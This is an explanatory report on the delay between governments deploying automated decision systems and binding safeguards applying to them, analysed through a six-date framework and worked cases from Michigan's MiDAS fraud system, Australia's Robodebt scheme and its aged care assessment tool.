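# How long governments take to adopt binding safeguards after deploying AI

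## What does it mean for safeguards to lag behind government use of AI?

Safeguards have often arrived after governments began using the software they cover. The lag is the time between the day a system first affects people and the day a binding safeguard begins to apply to it. A safeguard is a rule that limits such a system or protects the people subject to it, for example a right to have an official reconsider a refusal. The systems make official decisions about people or guide the officials who make them. Tax offices use them to choose which returns to inspect, welfare offices to check claims against other records and calculate payments, police forces to match faces on camera to photographs on file, and immigration departments to pick out visa applications that need a close look.

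"AI" is a loose term for the systems these agencies run. *Technology and Public Law*, the opening chapter of a legal study of automated government, distinguishes rule-based systems, which follow instructions that people wrote in advance, from machine learning systems, which infer their own rules from past data, and treats facial recognition as a further kind. Most of the systems governments run are rule-based. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of 200 uses across 11 functions of government, found long-standing rule-based systems, machine learning in selected places and little generative AI. The term "automated system" covers all of them here, because a claimant who loses a benefit to a crude formula needs a remedy as much as one who loses it to a neural network.

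Software appeals to agencies because it is cheaper and faster than staff and treats like cases alike more reliably. But *Technology and Public Law* also argues that governments have often tried new tools on the people with the least power, for example to predict unemployment fraud or reoffending, and seldom to predict insider trading by the wealthy. If so, safeguards may take longer to arrive, since poor claimants and prisoners are badly placed to sue or to lobby for a rule. Outsiders may not even know which systems exist. For the United Kingdom, *The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) could say only that there were at least 55 systems, based on a register that a legal charity keeps.

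### What safeguards do

Most safeguards are of one of these kinds:

- Notice: the agency tells people that software played a part in a decision about them.
- Human review: an official with the power to change the outcome examines it, either before it takes effect or on request.
- Explanation: the agency gives reasons that the person can check and dispute.
- Testing: the agency measures errors and bias before launch and at intervals afterwards.
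- Independent oversight: a body outside the agency, such as an auditor or a privacy regulator, can inspect the system and demand changes.
- Appeal: a tribunal or court can overturn the decision.
- Prohibition: the law bars a use outright, or bars it unless the agency meets set conditions.

Safeguards depend on one another. A right of appeal is of little use to people who never learn that a computer flagged their file, and those who appeal without an explanation have to guess what went wrong.

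Human review is the hardest safeguard to define, because people and software share decisions in many ways. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards list six: the software may summarise the facts and offer options, recommend a single outcome, carry out an outcome unless a human overrides it, pass the decision to a human, replace a human's decision with a different one, or do everything alone. A law that applies only to decisions made "solely" by a machine covers the last of these and perhaps little else. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards object that a token human step, with no real chance of changing the result, can take a decision outside such a law. A safeguard can therefore exist for years before it covers a particular system.

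### Soft law, internal directives and binding rules

Take one sentence: "An official must review every automated refusal of benefit." Its effect depends on where it appears.

A rule that a person must review each refused claim is soft law if it appears in a set of ethical principles or a voluntary code, like guidance and voluntary registers. An agency that ignores it may be embarrassed but faces no legal penalty. If the head of government or the finance ministry orders all departments to follow the rule, it becomes an internally binding directive. Officials have to obey it, and a superior can discipline them or withhold money if they do not. However, a claimant whose refusal nobody reviewed usually cannot enforce the order in court, and a later government can often withdraw it without a vote. The rule counts as a binding safeguard only if a court or another outside body can enforce it against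 the agency, and if it specifically addresses automated systems and covers the one in question.

Soft law, such as a voluntary code, is quick to write, but evidence from another field gives some reason to doubt that adopting it should count as the end of the delay. Brian Rappert studied codes of conduct drawn up in Britain to keep life science research from contributing to biological weapons. According to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), he concluded that such codes had largely failed to change what practitioners did and mostly restated existing practice. Drafting them did raise awareness, clarify who was responsible for what, and help people with different interests agree on an agenda. Soft law may therefore help prepare for a binding rule, but it does not substitute for one in the meantime.

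A serious objection to this strict way of counting is that a long lag in adopting AI-specific rules does not by itself prove that people had no remedy. Long before anyone wrote rules about algorithms, courts in many countries could strike down official decisions that were irrational, unfair or beyond an agency's powers, and privacy and equality laws applied to computers as well as clerks. However, Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards stress a practical weakness of general law: nobody can tell whether a system is lawful without knowing how it works, and people often learn of a system only after something has gone wrong. General law also depends on someone bringing a claim, whereas notice, testing and oversight can be required without one.

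### The state as operator and rule-maker

Unlike rules for banks or drug companies, rules for a government's own automated systems place the burden on the government itself. The ministry that runs a benefits system collects the savings from it and would pay for the extra reviewers and audits. In a parliamentary system, that ministry's minister also sits in the cabinet that decides which bills get time for debate. Claimants cannot move to a rival tax office or welfare agency, so the government also does not face the pressure that dissatisfied customers put on a firm.

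Software also shifts where policy is made. Unlike a statute, the code that implements it is usually neither debated in public nor open for anyone to read. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards argue that the British Parliament and courts, whose job is to scrutinise the executive, are poorly equipped to examine this code. They propose compulsory impact assessments before a department builds or buys a system, and audits that feed into judicial review, in which courts test whether official acts are legal. When a department buys a system from a private supplier, it may not understand the product or may be unable to publish how it works.

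Some factors could lead governments to regulate their own AI sooner than private AI. A government can quickly bind its own departments by order, without passing a bill or overcoming industry opposition. It knows about its own systems from the day it starts using them, whereas a regulator of private firms may have to discover what they are doing. Auditors, judges and opposition legislators also have their own reasons to look for problems in government. Theory alone is therefore not enough to predict whether government systems will get rules sooner or later than private ones.

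### Three ideas about why law runs late

In 1922, the American sociologist William Ogburn called this kind of delay "cultural lag." He distinguished material culture, meaning machines, factories and goods, from the "adaptive culture" of customs, laws and institutions through which a society adjusts to it. Material culture usually changes first, and until adaptive culture catches up, old rules govern new conditions badly.

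Ogburn's main test was compensation for industrial accidents in the United States. When people worked with simple tools and accidents were few, negligence law, which required an injured worker to show that the employer was at fault, worked well enough. Railways and powered machines made injuries common. From around 1840, courts also let employers escape liability if the worker had accepted the risks of the job, been careless, or been hurt through a fellow worker's mistake. Ogburn dated the need for a better system to between 1850 and 1870. By 1870 some 3.5 million men worked in industry, transport and trade, and at the accident rates of the 1910s about 3,500 of them would have died at work that year. Yet no general state compensation law was in force before 1910. By the start of 1922, all but six of the 48 states had one. Taking 1915 as the turning point, Ogburn put the lag at about half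 a century.

If Ogburn's pattern holds for government software, rules will come late, perhaps in a rush once a few places have acted. His evidence suggests that technology alone does not determine how long the delay lasts, since Germany and Austria had already passed workers' compensation laws in the 1880s. He also expected lags to pile up as inventions came faster.

Ogburn's method has two weaknesses. First, the end of the lag he studied is easy to date, but its beginning is not. He had no early accident statistics, so he had to infer when the need arose from coal output, iron production and miles of railway. An automated system is easier to date because it goes live on a particular day, though that is only one of six dates that a careful count has to keep separate. Second, the word "lag" implies that the later rule was the right one and that society should have had it earlier. Counting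 the years between two events does not require that judgement.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, offered a different explanation in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about the harm while they can still change the technology, and Collingridge argued that this rarely happens. By the time the consequences are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 its design would have been easy to alter, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time everybody could see the pollution, decades later, whole economies depended on the car. The article *Social Control of Technological Risks*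 adds that the knowledge comes late because a young technology is still changing, and its effects show only when people deploy it widely and build other arrangements around it.

Collingridge's dilemma predicts that safeguards will be delayed until harm becomes visible, and then delayed further because the agency has come to depend on the system. The longer the system has run, the more expensive a rule becomes. Collingridge did not conclude that control was hopeless. He advised favoring decisions whose mistakes people can spot quickly and undo cheaply, and keeping other options open. Genus and Stirling complain that writers who cite the dilemma tend to overlook much of this advice. For a benefits office, following it might mean keeping the old procedure and its trained staff in place until the new software has proved reliable, which is the expense that automation is meant to remove.

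Croy doubts that the choice Collingridge describes, between acting in ignorance and acting too late, is so stark. If nobody could predict anything about a new technology, nobody could judge how much it was worth giving up to keep it correctable. Most technologies fall somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late; the effects of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. This criticism applies strongly to government programs that use fixed rules to process benefit claims. These programs do what clerks did before, and an agency can guess in advance that they will sometimes use wrong data or misstate the law. Ignorance is therefore a weak excuse for a long delay in adopting safeguards, and dependence on the system or reluctance to act is a better explanation. Collingridge's argument is stronger for machine learning and face matching.

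The law professor Gary Marchant attributed the lag to a difference in speed and called it the pacing problem. A chapter by Marchant in the 2011 volume contrasted the exponential growth of computing power and genetic data with legal institutions that were, if anything, slowing down. American agencies had to produce more and more analysis to defend a regulation in court, and legislatures returned to a subject only at long intervals, often after a crisis. Laws also tend to be written as if conditions will not change. In 1990 the US Congress tied graduated penalties for smog to the ozone standard then in force, although the same statute required the environmental regulator to review that standard every five years. The regulator changed the standard in 1997, the penalties no longer made sense, and years of litigation followed. The remedies Marchant and colleagues list include laws that expire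 unless renewed, compulsory periodic reviews, and regulation by broad principle.

If the pacing problem is the main cause, newer systems should wait longer for their rules than older ones did, and rules should be out of date more often when they arrive. The waiting times are hard to compare because, as of December 2026, any completed lag for a system that went live in 2020 is under seven years. A list of finished cases will therefore make recent governments look quick whether or not they are. The pacing problem also fits poorly with much of government computing, which the OECD found to be long-standing and rule-based. Slow legislatures can explain why a law took years to reach software that barely changed in the meantime, but fast-moving technology hardly can.

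### Why forecasters want the numbers

People who forecast AI policy face questions such as whether a country will adopt binding rules for its agencies, or for developers of the most advanced "frontier" models, within five years. They commonly start with a base rate, which is how often the same thing has happened in similar cases over the same span of time. The set of similar cases is called the reference class. For example, if 8 of 20 past systems had come under a binding safeguard within ten years of launch (these figures are invented), a forecaster might start from 40 per cent for the next system and adjust from there.

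Past delays in government are one of the few sources for estimating how long AI rules take to adopt. Laws aimed at frontier models are too new and too few to have much of a track record, and politicians' promises are a poor guide to dates. Government systems go back decades across many countries and agencies, and many left dated records.

Ogburn's fifty-year lag in accident compensation shows why the reference class needs care. Anyone who used it as the model would have expected almost nothing to happen for a generation, and would have been badly wrong about Germany. Cases where no binding rule has yet been adopted need the same care. If a system has run for four years without one, the wait is at least four years, but it may or may not exceed ten. Leaving such systems out lowers the average, because the slowest governments are the most likely to be missing.

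## Which two dates should be compared?

Measuring a lag requires a start date and an end date, and a government system usually has several candidates for each. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used to find fraud, began issuing accusations in 2013. Counting from then, Michigan's response took about two years if the end date is when the agency withdrew the system's worst feature, three and a half if it is when a law came into force, and ten if it is when a court approved compensation. These figures measure different things, so an average that mixes them would not be meaningful.

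### Six dates and one sum

Six dates cover most of what can happen to a system:

- T0, first live use: the system first affects real people outside a test.
- T1, disclosure: the public can first know that the system is in use.
- T2, official finding: a court, auditor, inquiry, regulator or minister first says that safeguards are missing or inadequate.
- T3, adoption: a legislature or government enacts or issues a binding safeguard.
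- T4, application: that safeguard begins to apply to the system.
- T5, compliance: there is evidence that the agency meets the safeguard.

The headline lag, defined at the outset, is T4 minus T0. It ends when the safeguard starts to apply because a statute that has not yet taken effect protects nobody. It does not extend to compliance because evidence of compliance is patchy and often comes from the agency itself.

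The headline lag splits into four parts:

T4 − T0 = (T1 − T0) + (T2 − T1) + (T3 − T2) + (T4 − T3)

The four intervals add up to the total delay, T4 − T0, because the middle dates cancel. A long T1 − T0 points to secrecy, since people were subject to the system but could not know about it. A long T2 − T1 suggests denial, since the system was public but nobody in authority would admit that safeguards were missing. A long T3 − T2 means that lawmaking was slow after officials recognized the problem, and a long T4 − T3 means that the legislature gave agencies a long transition.

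These readings are first guesses. A court can rule only after somebody sues, so a long T2 − T1 may reflect poor claimants' lack of lawyers more than official denial. A part can also be negative, for example when a legislature acts before any auditor reports. If no official body ever comments on a system, T2 does not exist, and only the combined interval T3 − T1 can be measured.

### MiDAS, date by date

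Michigan's agency and its contractors began work on the software, MiDAS, in 2011. *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), published by Justia, describes a program built on logic trees that treated claimants as having committed fraud if they did not return a questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers. According to a filing from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS also collected the money by intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages. Government Technology reports that it did so without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, on cases that dated back as far as 2007. T0 is therefore 1 October 2013. The age of the cases does not matter because nobody was subject to the system in 2007.

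T1, the date of disclosure, is the weakest date. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (April 2016) refers to a year of the Michigan television station's own stories about the system's flaws, which puts disclosure at about April 2015 at the latest. Someone who followed state contracts may have known much earlier.

The official finding came in February 2016, when the Michigan Auditor General published *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016). The agency had warning before then, as the number of appeals waiting for a judge had peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to the auditors' count in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (5 February 2016).

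Governor Rick Snyder signed the first binding safeguard on 9 January 2017 (Associated Press, 2017). Under the Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 4982* (2016), the agency may not base a fraud finding "solely on a computer-identified discrepancy". An employee or agent must examine the facts and independently determine that the violation was willful. The law also bars the agency from using prorated quarterly wages to reduce benefits. It took effect on 9 April 2017, 90 days after enactment.

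With T1 set at 21 April 2015, the date a year before that FOX 17 report, the parts come out like this:

| Part | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 − T0 | 1 October 2013 | 21 April 2015 | 567 |
| T2 − T1 | 21 April 2015 | 5 February 2016 | 290 |
| T3 − T2 | 5 February 2016 | 9 January 2017 | 339 |
| T4 − T3 | 9 January 2017 | 9 April 2017 | 90 |
| Headline lag | 1 October 2013 | 9 April 2017 | 1,286 |

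The total, about 3.5 years, does not depend on the uncertain date for T1. If the public could have known about MiDAS from launch, the first part falls to zero, the second grows to 857 days, and the delay that looked like secrecy starts to look like denial. T3 − T2 also understates the time spent on lawmaking. Representative Roger Victory introduced the bill on 13 October 2015, according to MichiganVotes' *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522*, almost four months before the audit appeared. The legislature therefore needed about 15 months, of which T3 − T2 covers 11.

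Compliance is even harder to date. In the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017), officials stated that only trained staff had made fraud findings since August 2015. If so, the agency complied 20 months before it had to. But staff had also been involved in roughly 28,000 of the earlier cases, and when the agency re-examined 14,454 of these, it overturned 6,872, or 47.5 per cent. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that a review by the state had found 93 per cent of the cases decided by the computer alone to be wrong. Staff involvement was therefore associated with fewer errors, but it did not ensure correct findings. An outside audit of findings made after April 2017 would be much better evidence for T5 than the agency's statement that staff now decide.

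### What other end dates would give

Someone who wanted to make Michigan look quick or slow could choose among these:

| End of the count | Date | Years after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Agency stops fully automated findings | 7 August 2015 | 1.8 |
| Auditors' first report | 5 February 2016 | 2.3 |
| Press reports state review of fraud cases | 16 December 2016 | 3.2 |
| Governor signs the human-review law | 9 January 2017 | 3.3 |
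| Human-review law applies | 9 April 2017 | 3.5 |
| Changes to rules on fraud notices apply | 1 July 2018 | 4.7 |
| State supreme court allows claims for damages | 26 July 2022 | 8.8 |
| Court gives settlement final approval | 29 January 2024 | 10.3 |

The earliest date marks a change of practice. The agency could have switched the feature back on at any time before April 2017, and no claimant could then have gone to court over the new rule. The July 2018 date belongs to a package of eight laws from December 2017. According to the Associated Press (2017), the package reduced fraud penalties and gave accused people more access to an advocacy service. The notices section of the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Employment Security Act*, as in force from July 2018, required the agency to look up an accused person's most recent address and write there. This requirement applied whether a computer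 or a clerk had made the accusation, so it does not count as a safeguard on automated systems.

The last two dates come from *Bauserman*, a class action that claimants filed in 2015. The Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) recounts that the state supreme court held in April 2019 that the suit was in time, but only for people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015. In July 2022 the court held that they could seek damages. The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, and the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) records the final approval. Bridge Michigan reported that more than 3,000 people stood to receive a share, while the agency said it had falsely accused about 20,000. These dates measure how long compensation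 took, not how long Michigan took to constrain its software.

This section uses MiDAS as an example because its dates are unusually well documented and coding it involves nearly every difficulty that coders face. A single notorious case is a poor guide to the typical delay, and David Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, complains in *The Automated State* (2024) that critics keep recycling MiDAS and other worst cases.

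### Cases that are hard to code

A pilot counts as deployment if officials act on its results. If a welfare office runs new software beside its staff and discards the output, deployment has not begun. If the office uses the output to stop payments to 500 people in one town, T0 is the date it does so, even if the national rollout follows three years later. Counting from the rollout would shorten the measured lag by three years, although people in that town were waiting for safeguards the whole time. But counting from a tiny pilot could make the lag much longer than most claimants experienced. Recording both dates, and using the pilot date for the headline lag, deals with most of this problem.

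**Upgrades.** Agencies patch their software constantly, and resetting T0 at every patch would make all lags short. T0 should reset only when a change alters what the software decides or the kind of evidence it uses, for instance when a program that used to flag files begins to refuse claims. Michigan made the opposite change in August 2015, when MiDAS went from deciding to flagging. MiDAS could be split into an automated accusation system that ran for 1.8 years and ended without a rule, and a flagging tool that ran for another 1.7 years before a rule was adopted. Treating it as one system is better, because the agency kept the software and the 2017 law exists to keep the automated accusations off.

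A law that permits or encourages automation counts as a safeguard only if it also limits the system or gives people a right against it. On 29 October 2013, four weeks after launch, Michigan's governor signed a package of unemployment bills. *Snyder signs unemployment insurance reforms* (State of Michigan, 2013) presented the package as a way to reduce fraud. Counting the first statute to touch the programme would therefore give Michigan a lag of 28 days. Many statutes both authorise and limit automation, and in those cases only the limiting clause should set the date.

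A court ruling that strikes down a system is an official finding (T2). It also counts as T4 only if it sets a standard that binds the agency's next system too. Settlements are harder to classify. *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that the agency's 1 February 2017 agreement with plaintiffs in a federal suit codified practices adopted since 2015, including a pause in collection while an appeal is pending. If a court could enforce those terms for every claimant, the headline lag would end 67 days earlier. That is unclear from the announcement, so the statute is the safer end point.

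**Cancelled systems.** When an agency scraps a system before any rule covers it, the harm may end, but this should not count as adopting a safeguard. No rule was made, and the government could buy a similar product the next year. Dropping the case would hide the government's failure to adopt a safeguard. The time from launch to cancellation is best kept as a minimum wait, which makes the case right-censored.

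All of these choices assume that the coder can tell whether a rule covers a system. Engstrom points out that drafters struggle with this, because a definition aimed at sophisticated machine learning misses low-tech tools that governments have used for decades, while a broad one covers nearly everything a modern government does. A law on "artificial intelligence" might not have covered MiDAS, which used logic trees. Michigan's legislators avoided the problem by regulating accusations based on a computer's output.

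### When the rule is older than the system

Some rules on automated decisions predate the systems they cover, which makes the headline lag negative. France's data protection law of 6 January 1978 forbade administrative decisions that judged a person's behaviour solely on the basis of an automated profile, and gave people a right to know and contest the reasoning behind automated results used against them. Article 15 of the European Union's 1995 data protection directive gave people a right not to be subject to certain significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated them. Member states had to write the directive into national law by October 1998. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, replaced Article 15 with a broader version.

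A hypothetical benefits program that went live in January 2010 would have a lag of minus 32 years measured against the French law, about minus 11 against a national law that implemented the directive on time, and plus 8.4 against the GDPR.

There is a good case for counting these provisions. They explicitly address automated decisions, and courts and data protection authorities can enforce them, so they meet the definition of a binding safeguard if they cover the system in question. Leaving them out would also bias the data. For governments that legislated early, the data would omit the short lags and keep only the long ones from cases that needed an extra rule. Europe would then look slower than the United States because it had legislated earlier.

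The argument against counting these provisions as safeguards is that they may cover very little. All three apply only to decisions made "solely" by a machine, or almost solely, so a token human step may be enough to avoid them. Article 15 and Article 22 also let a state authorise automated decisions by law if that law contains suitable protections, so the government that runs the system can help write its own exception. And if a rule was in force for years while a system did harm, its existence is weak evidence that people were protected.

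The lag becomes misleading if we also count general laws that don't mention computers. The plaintiffs in the Michigan Supreme Court case *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) relied on the due process clause of the 1963 state constitution. If that clause counted as a safeguard, MiDAS would have a lag of about minus 50 years, which would suggest that the state had prepared well for a system that falsely accused about 20,000 people. General law also left claimants unsure of their protections. In June 2023, the Sixth Circuit ruled for two agency supervisors in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* because the four remaining plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures violated any clearly established law.

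Engstrom would give general law more weight. He expects most disputes over government AI to end up in court under existing statutes, because automation produces successes as well as horror stories and legislatures will rarely pass tailored rules unless outrages pile up. He may well be right about where most disputes will end up, but in Michigan the tailored rule took 3.5 years and the constitutional suit took more than ten. Engstrom also notes that challenges to individual benefit decisions do little to fix systemic problems.

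A workable rule is to count an older provision only if it addresses automated decisions and covers the system as officials actually used it. General law never counts. Where an official's part in the decision leaves coverage in doubt, the lag runs to the first later rule that clearly applies, and the older one is recorded beside it. Negative lags should enter any average as zero, meaning that people were protected from launch. Otherwise one old statute can distort the average. For example, lags of 3, 5 and minus 32 years average minus 8, which is not close to any of the three.

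### Liu's three lags

Embodied AI is AI in machines that act in the physical world, such as warehouse robots. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), Shaoshan Liu, who directs embodied AI research at an institute in Shenzhen, proposes dividing the delay differently, into three lags. The observational lag is the time before deployment and its effects on tasks become reliably visible. The institutional lag is the time institutions then take to begin a substantive response to a verified signal. The distributive lag is the time before support reaches the workers or regions affected.

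Liu's observational lag resembles T1 − T0 but is stricter. The public may know that a system exists long before anyone has reliable figures on what it does, so in practice the lag often extends towards T2. In Michigan, the press was covering the case by spring 2015, but the state's count of wrong accusations did not become public until December 2016.

Liu's institutional lag starts near T2 and can end before T3. It ends with a substantive response, which means one that changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded adjustment scheme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count, and this report treats soft law the same way. Opening a review is much easier than enacting a safeguard, so a government could end this lag within weeks and never adopt a rule.

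None of the six dates corresponds to the distributive lag. The nearest equivalent in the MiDAS case is the wait for compensation, which lasted until 2024 for members of the *Bauserman* class.

Liu also asks for measures of coverage, such as the share of deployments that standardised reports include, since a government may respond quickly to the few systems it can see. The same concern applies to government software. Outsiders often cannot list the systems in use, so any collection of dated cases leans towards those that somebody exposed. Liu's framework has not yet been used to measure a lag. As an illustration, he describes a warehouse where a formal review would begin once robots' operating hours rise by more than 20 per cent in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fall by more than 10 per cent. This trigger has not been validated empirically, and he calls for pilots to test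 such thresholds.

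## What has become binding in Australia since Robodebt?

Little has become binding, and none of it would have stopped Robodebt. Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme in which Centrelink, the Australian welfare agency, used averaged tax records to demand repayments that the law did not support. The government gave up the method in 2019, and in July 2023 a Royal Commission, the most powerful form of public inquiry in Australia, condemned it. As of 6 December 2026, no federal statute set general standards for automated decisions in government. A narrow duty to describe such decisions in privacy policies was due to take effect on 10 December. The health department had already been using an algorithm for more than a year to set older people's home care funding, and its assessors had no power to correct the result.

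### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australian benefits for students and people out of work depend on earnings in each fortnight. Claimants reported those earnings to Centrelink every two weeks, while employers reported pay to the tax office once a year. Centrelink had long compared the two sets of records and had staff investigate mismatches. Robodebt's software instead divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as what the person had earned in each one. The average was accurate only if their pay was steady, and many benefit claimants find or lose a job during the year.

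In an example with invented figures, a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight, though the real rule had more steps. She reports everything correctly and owes nothing.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
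|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $2,000 | $0 |
| What the average shows | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged figure | not claimed | $50 |

The software calculates an overpayment of $450 for each of her 13 fortnights on benefit, a debt of $5,850. Her annual earnings of $26,000 are correct, and the software gets only the timing of those earnings wrong.

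Centrelink left people to prove their debts wrong, although an agency that claims a debt ordinarily has to prove it. It wrote to people asking them to confirm or correct their income online, and if they did not answer, or could not find payslips from years before, it relied on their averaged income. Dropping the staff checks also let Centrelink send about 20,000 letters a week after the national rollout, where it had once handled about that many cases in a year.

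The Robodebt pilot began in 2015 and the online version went national in 2016. Newspapers were reporting false debts by December 2016. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, criticised the unclear letters and the poor help for people who received them, but not the legality of averaging income. The government stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone in November 2019, days before it conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt had no legal basis. In 2021 the judge who approved a class action settlement said the government had unlawfully demanded more than $1.7 billion from some 433,000 people.

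General law therefore ended the scheme, as Engstrom would expect, but it took four years. The Royal Commission found that lawyers in the social services department had warned before the pilot that averaging did not fit the legislation. The court's orders settled one woman's debt but set no standard for later systems. Under the rule for cancelled systems, Robodebt counts as a case with no binding safeguard and a wait of at least 3.9 years, even if the pilot began on the last day of 2015.

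Robodebt failed even though the government already had official advice, none of which was binding. In 2004 the Administrative Review Council, a body that advised the Attorney-General, published 27 principles for automated decisions, including that software should not exercise discretion. The Ombudsman and other agencies turned the principles into a practical guide in 2007, eight years before Centrelink built Robodebt.

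### From a recommendation to a promise

The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations, two of which concern automation in general. In Recommendation 17.1, it asked the government to consider legislating for a consistent framework, with a clear path to review, plain-language explanations on departments' websites, and publication of business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. In Recommendation 17.2, it asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government accepted both, but this committed it to rather little because the Commission had only asked it to consider the changes.

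The public consultation began sixteen months later. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024), it ran from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025, and officials spoke with 46 stakeholders and received more than 40 submissions and 20 survey responses. The department posted a summary in August 2025 and committed to using the feedback to implement recommendation 17.1.

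The next public step came in July 2026, when the government listed a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies among its AI safety priorities and put the Attorney-General in charge of it. Neither iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* nor Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026) reported a date for legislation. Three years after the Royal Commission, the government had moved from accepting the idea of a framework to promising to develop one.

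On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of the House of Representatives, introduced a private member's bill. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to disclose where they use automated decisions, provide human oversight and override for high-risk ones, and offer a quick right to review. Chaney argues that Parliament has been putting out "spot fires one broken system at a time", so an agency nobody is watching can repeat the same mistake. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that groups representing older people and people with disabilities backed the call for safeguards. The bill cannot pass the House without support from the governing Labor Party, which holds a majority there.

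There is a case for taking time over a general statute, because one definition has to fit tax assessments, visas, pensions and environmental approvals, and Engstrom warns that definitions can catch too much or too little. But the delay is harder to defend because departments did not hold back from new automation in the meantime.

Since September 2024, an internally binding directive from the Digital Transformation Agency, which oversees federal computing, has required departments to name officials responsible for AI and to publish statements on how they use it.

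### What agencies must publish from 10 December 2026

Parliament amended the Privacy Act in December 2024 and allowed two years to prepare for the new duty. The duty applies to "APP entities", meaning those bound by the Australian Privacy Principles. The Act defines these to include federal agencies as well as private organisations, although Pollock describes the duty as one on companies. Some intelligence agencies are exempt, and state governments fall under their own laws.

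The duty applies when an agency has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it, if the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect a person's rights or interests and the program uses personal information about that person. The Act gives the grant or refusal of a statutory benefit as an example of such a decision. The agency's privacy policy must then state what kinds of personal information such programs use and what kinds of decisions they make or help to make.

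This wording is broader than the European provisions on decisions made "solely" by a machine, because it still covers a system when an official signs off at the end. It also has no exemption for older systems, so decisions made after the start date count even if the agency installed the software years before.

The agency has to disclose little, though. It need not tell a person that software influenced their case, publish the formula, test for errors or let anyone change the outcome. Had the duty applied in 2016, Centrelink could have met it by stating that its computers compared tax and benefit records to identify debts, without mentioning the averaging that caused the problem.

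Agencies' record with existing transparency rules is also poor. In January 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the privacy and freedom of information regulator, published a review of 23 agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions. iTnews reported that only four disclosed that they did so, and nine more referred to automation without confirming that they used it. None published a policy on its use. The new duty counts as a binding notice safeguard because the regulator can investigate breaches, but agencies' record suggests that some may not comply by 10 December.

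### The aged care tool

The Integrated Assessment Tool is software that determines how much government-funded help an older person gets at home. An assessor interviews the person, sometimes for up to three hours, and enters the answers. One algorithm then assigns a funding classification, and another assigns a priority in the queue. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the classification algorithm as rules-based, so it is not machine learning.

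An official called the assessment delegate signs off the result but cannot alter the classification. Senator David Pocock asked at a hearing what the delegate was for. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a department official replied that the delegate's decision was to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers described the person accurately. Assessors' written notes go into the support plan but not the calculation. The law makes a human the formal decision-maker but gives them only the token role that Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards warned about.

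Assessors could use the override in a small 2022 trial in which actors played the older people. Officials told the Senate that the government decided to remove it in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget. Papers released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) show that it remained in the software for certain short-term programs and for residential care. The manual issued the day before launch told assessors not to use it to move someone from one ongoing home support level to another.

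The government did this because, under the old system, people with similar needs got very different amounts depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Assessors approved 20 to 25 per cent of home care packages at the highest level nationally, but as many as 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. A fixed formula removes that kind of unfairness, and an unlimited override could bring it back.

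The testing did not show that removing assessors' discretion would be safe. The department collected 22,002 assessments in a three-month trial in 2023 and hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. Taylor Fry advised that it was prudent to run such a classification for a period without direct effects on funding, and said its review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. Assessors then completed more than 200,000 assessments with the tool in 2024–25, which the department used to revise the algorithm. The Ombudsman later objected that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

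The tool took its present form on 1 November 2025, when a new Aged Care Act came into force and the software went from informing decisions to determining them. That makes it the sensible start date (T0). Counting from the tool's use in 2024 would add more than a year to the interval.

Around 800 people had asked for an internal review by the time of the Senate hearing, which The Medical Republic reported in April 2026. A Senate inquiry later heard a figure of 834, according to iTnews. These figures count requests for review, a narrower category than complaints. Officials had completed 181 reviews and changed 24 of those decisions, or 13 per cent. That rate cannot be applied to everyone assessed, because people who ask for a review are not a random sample, and many who received too little may never have asked.

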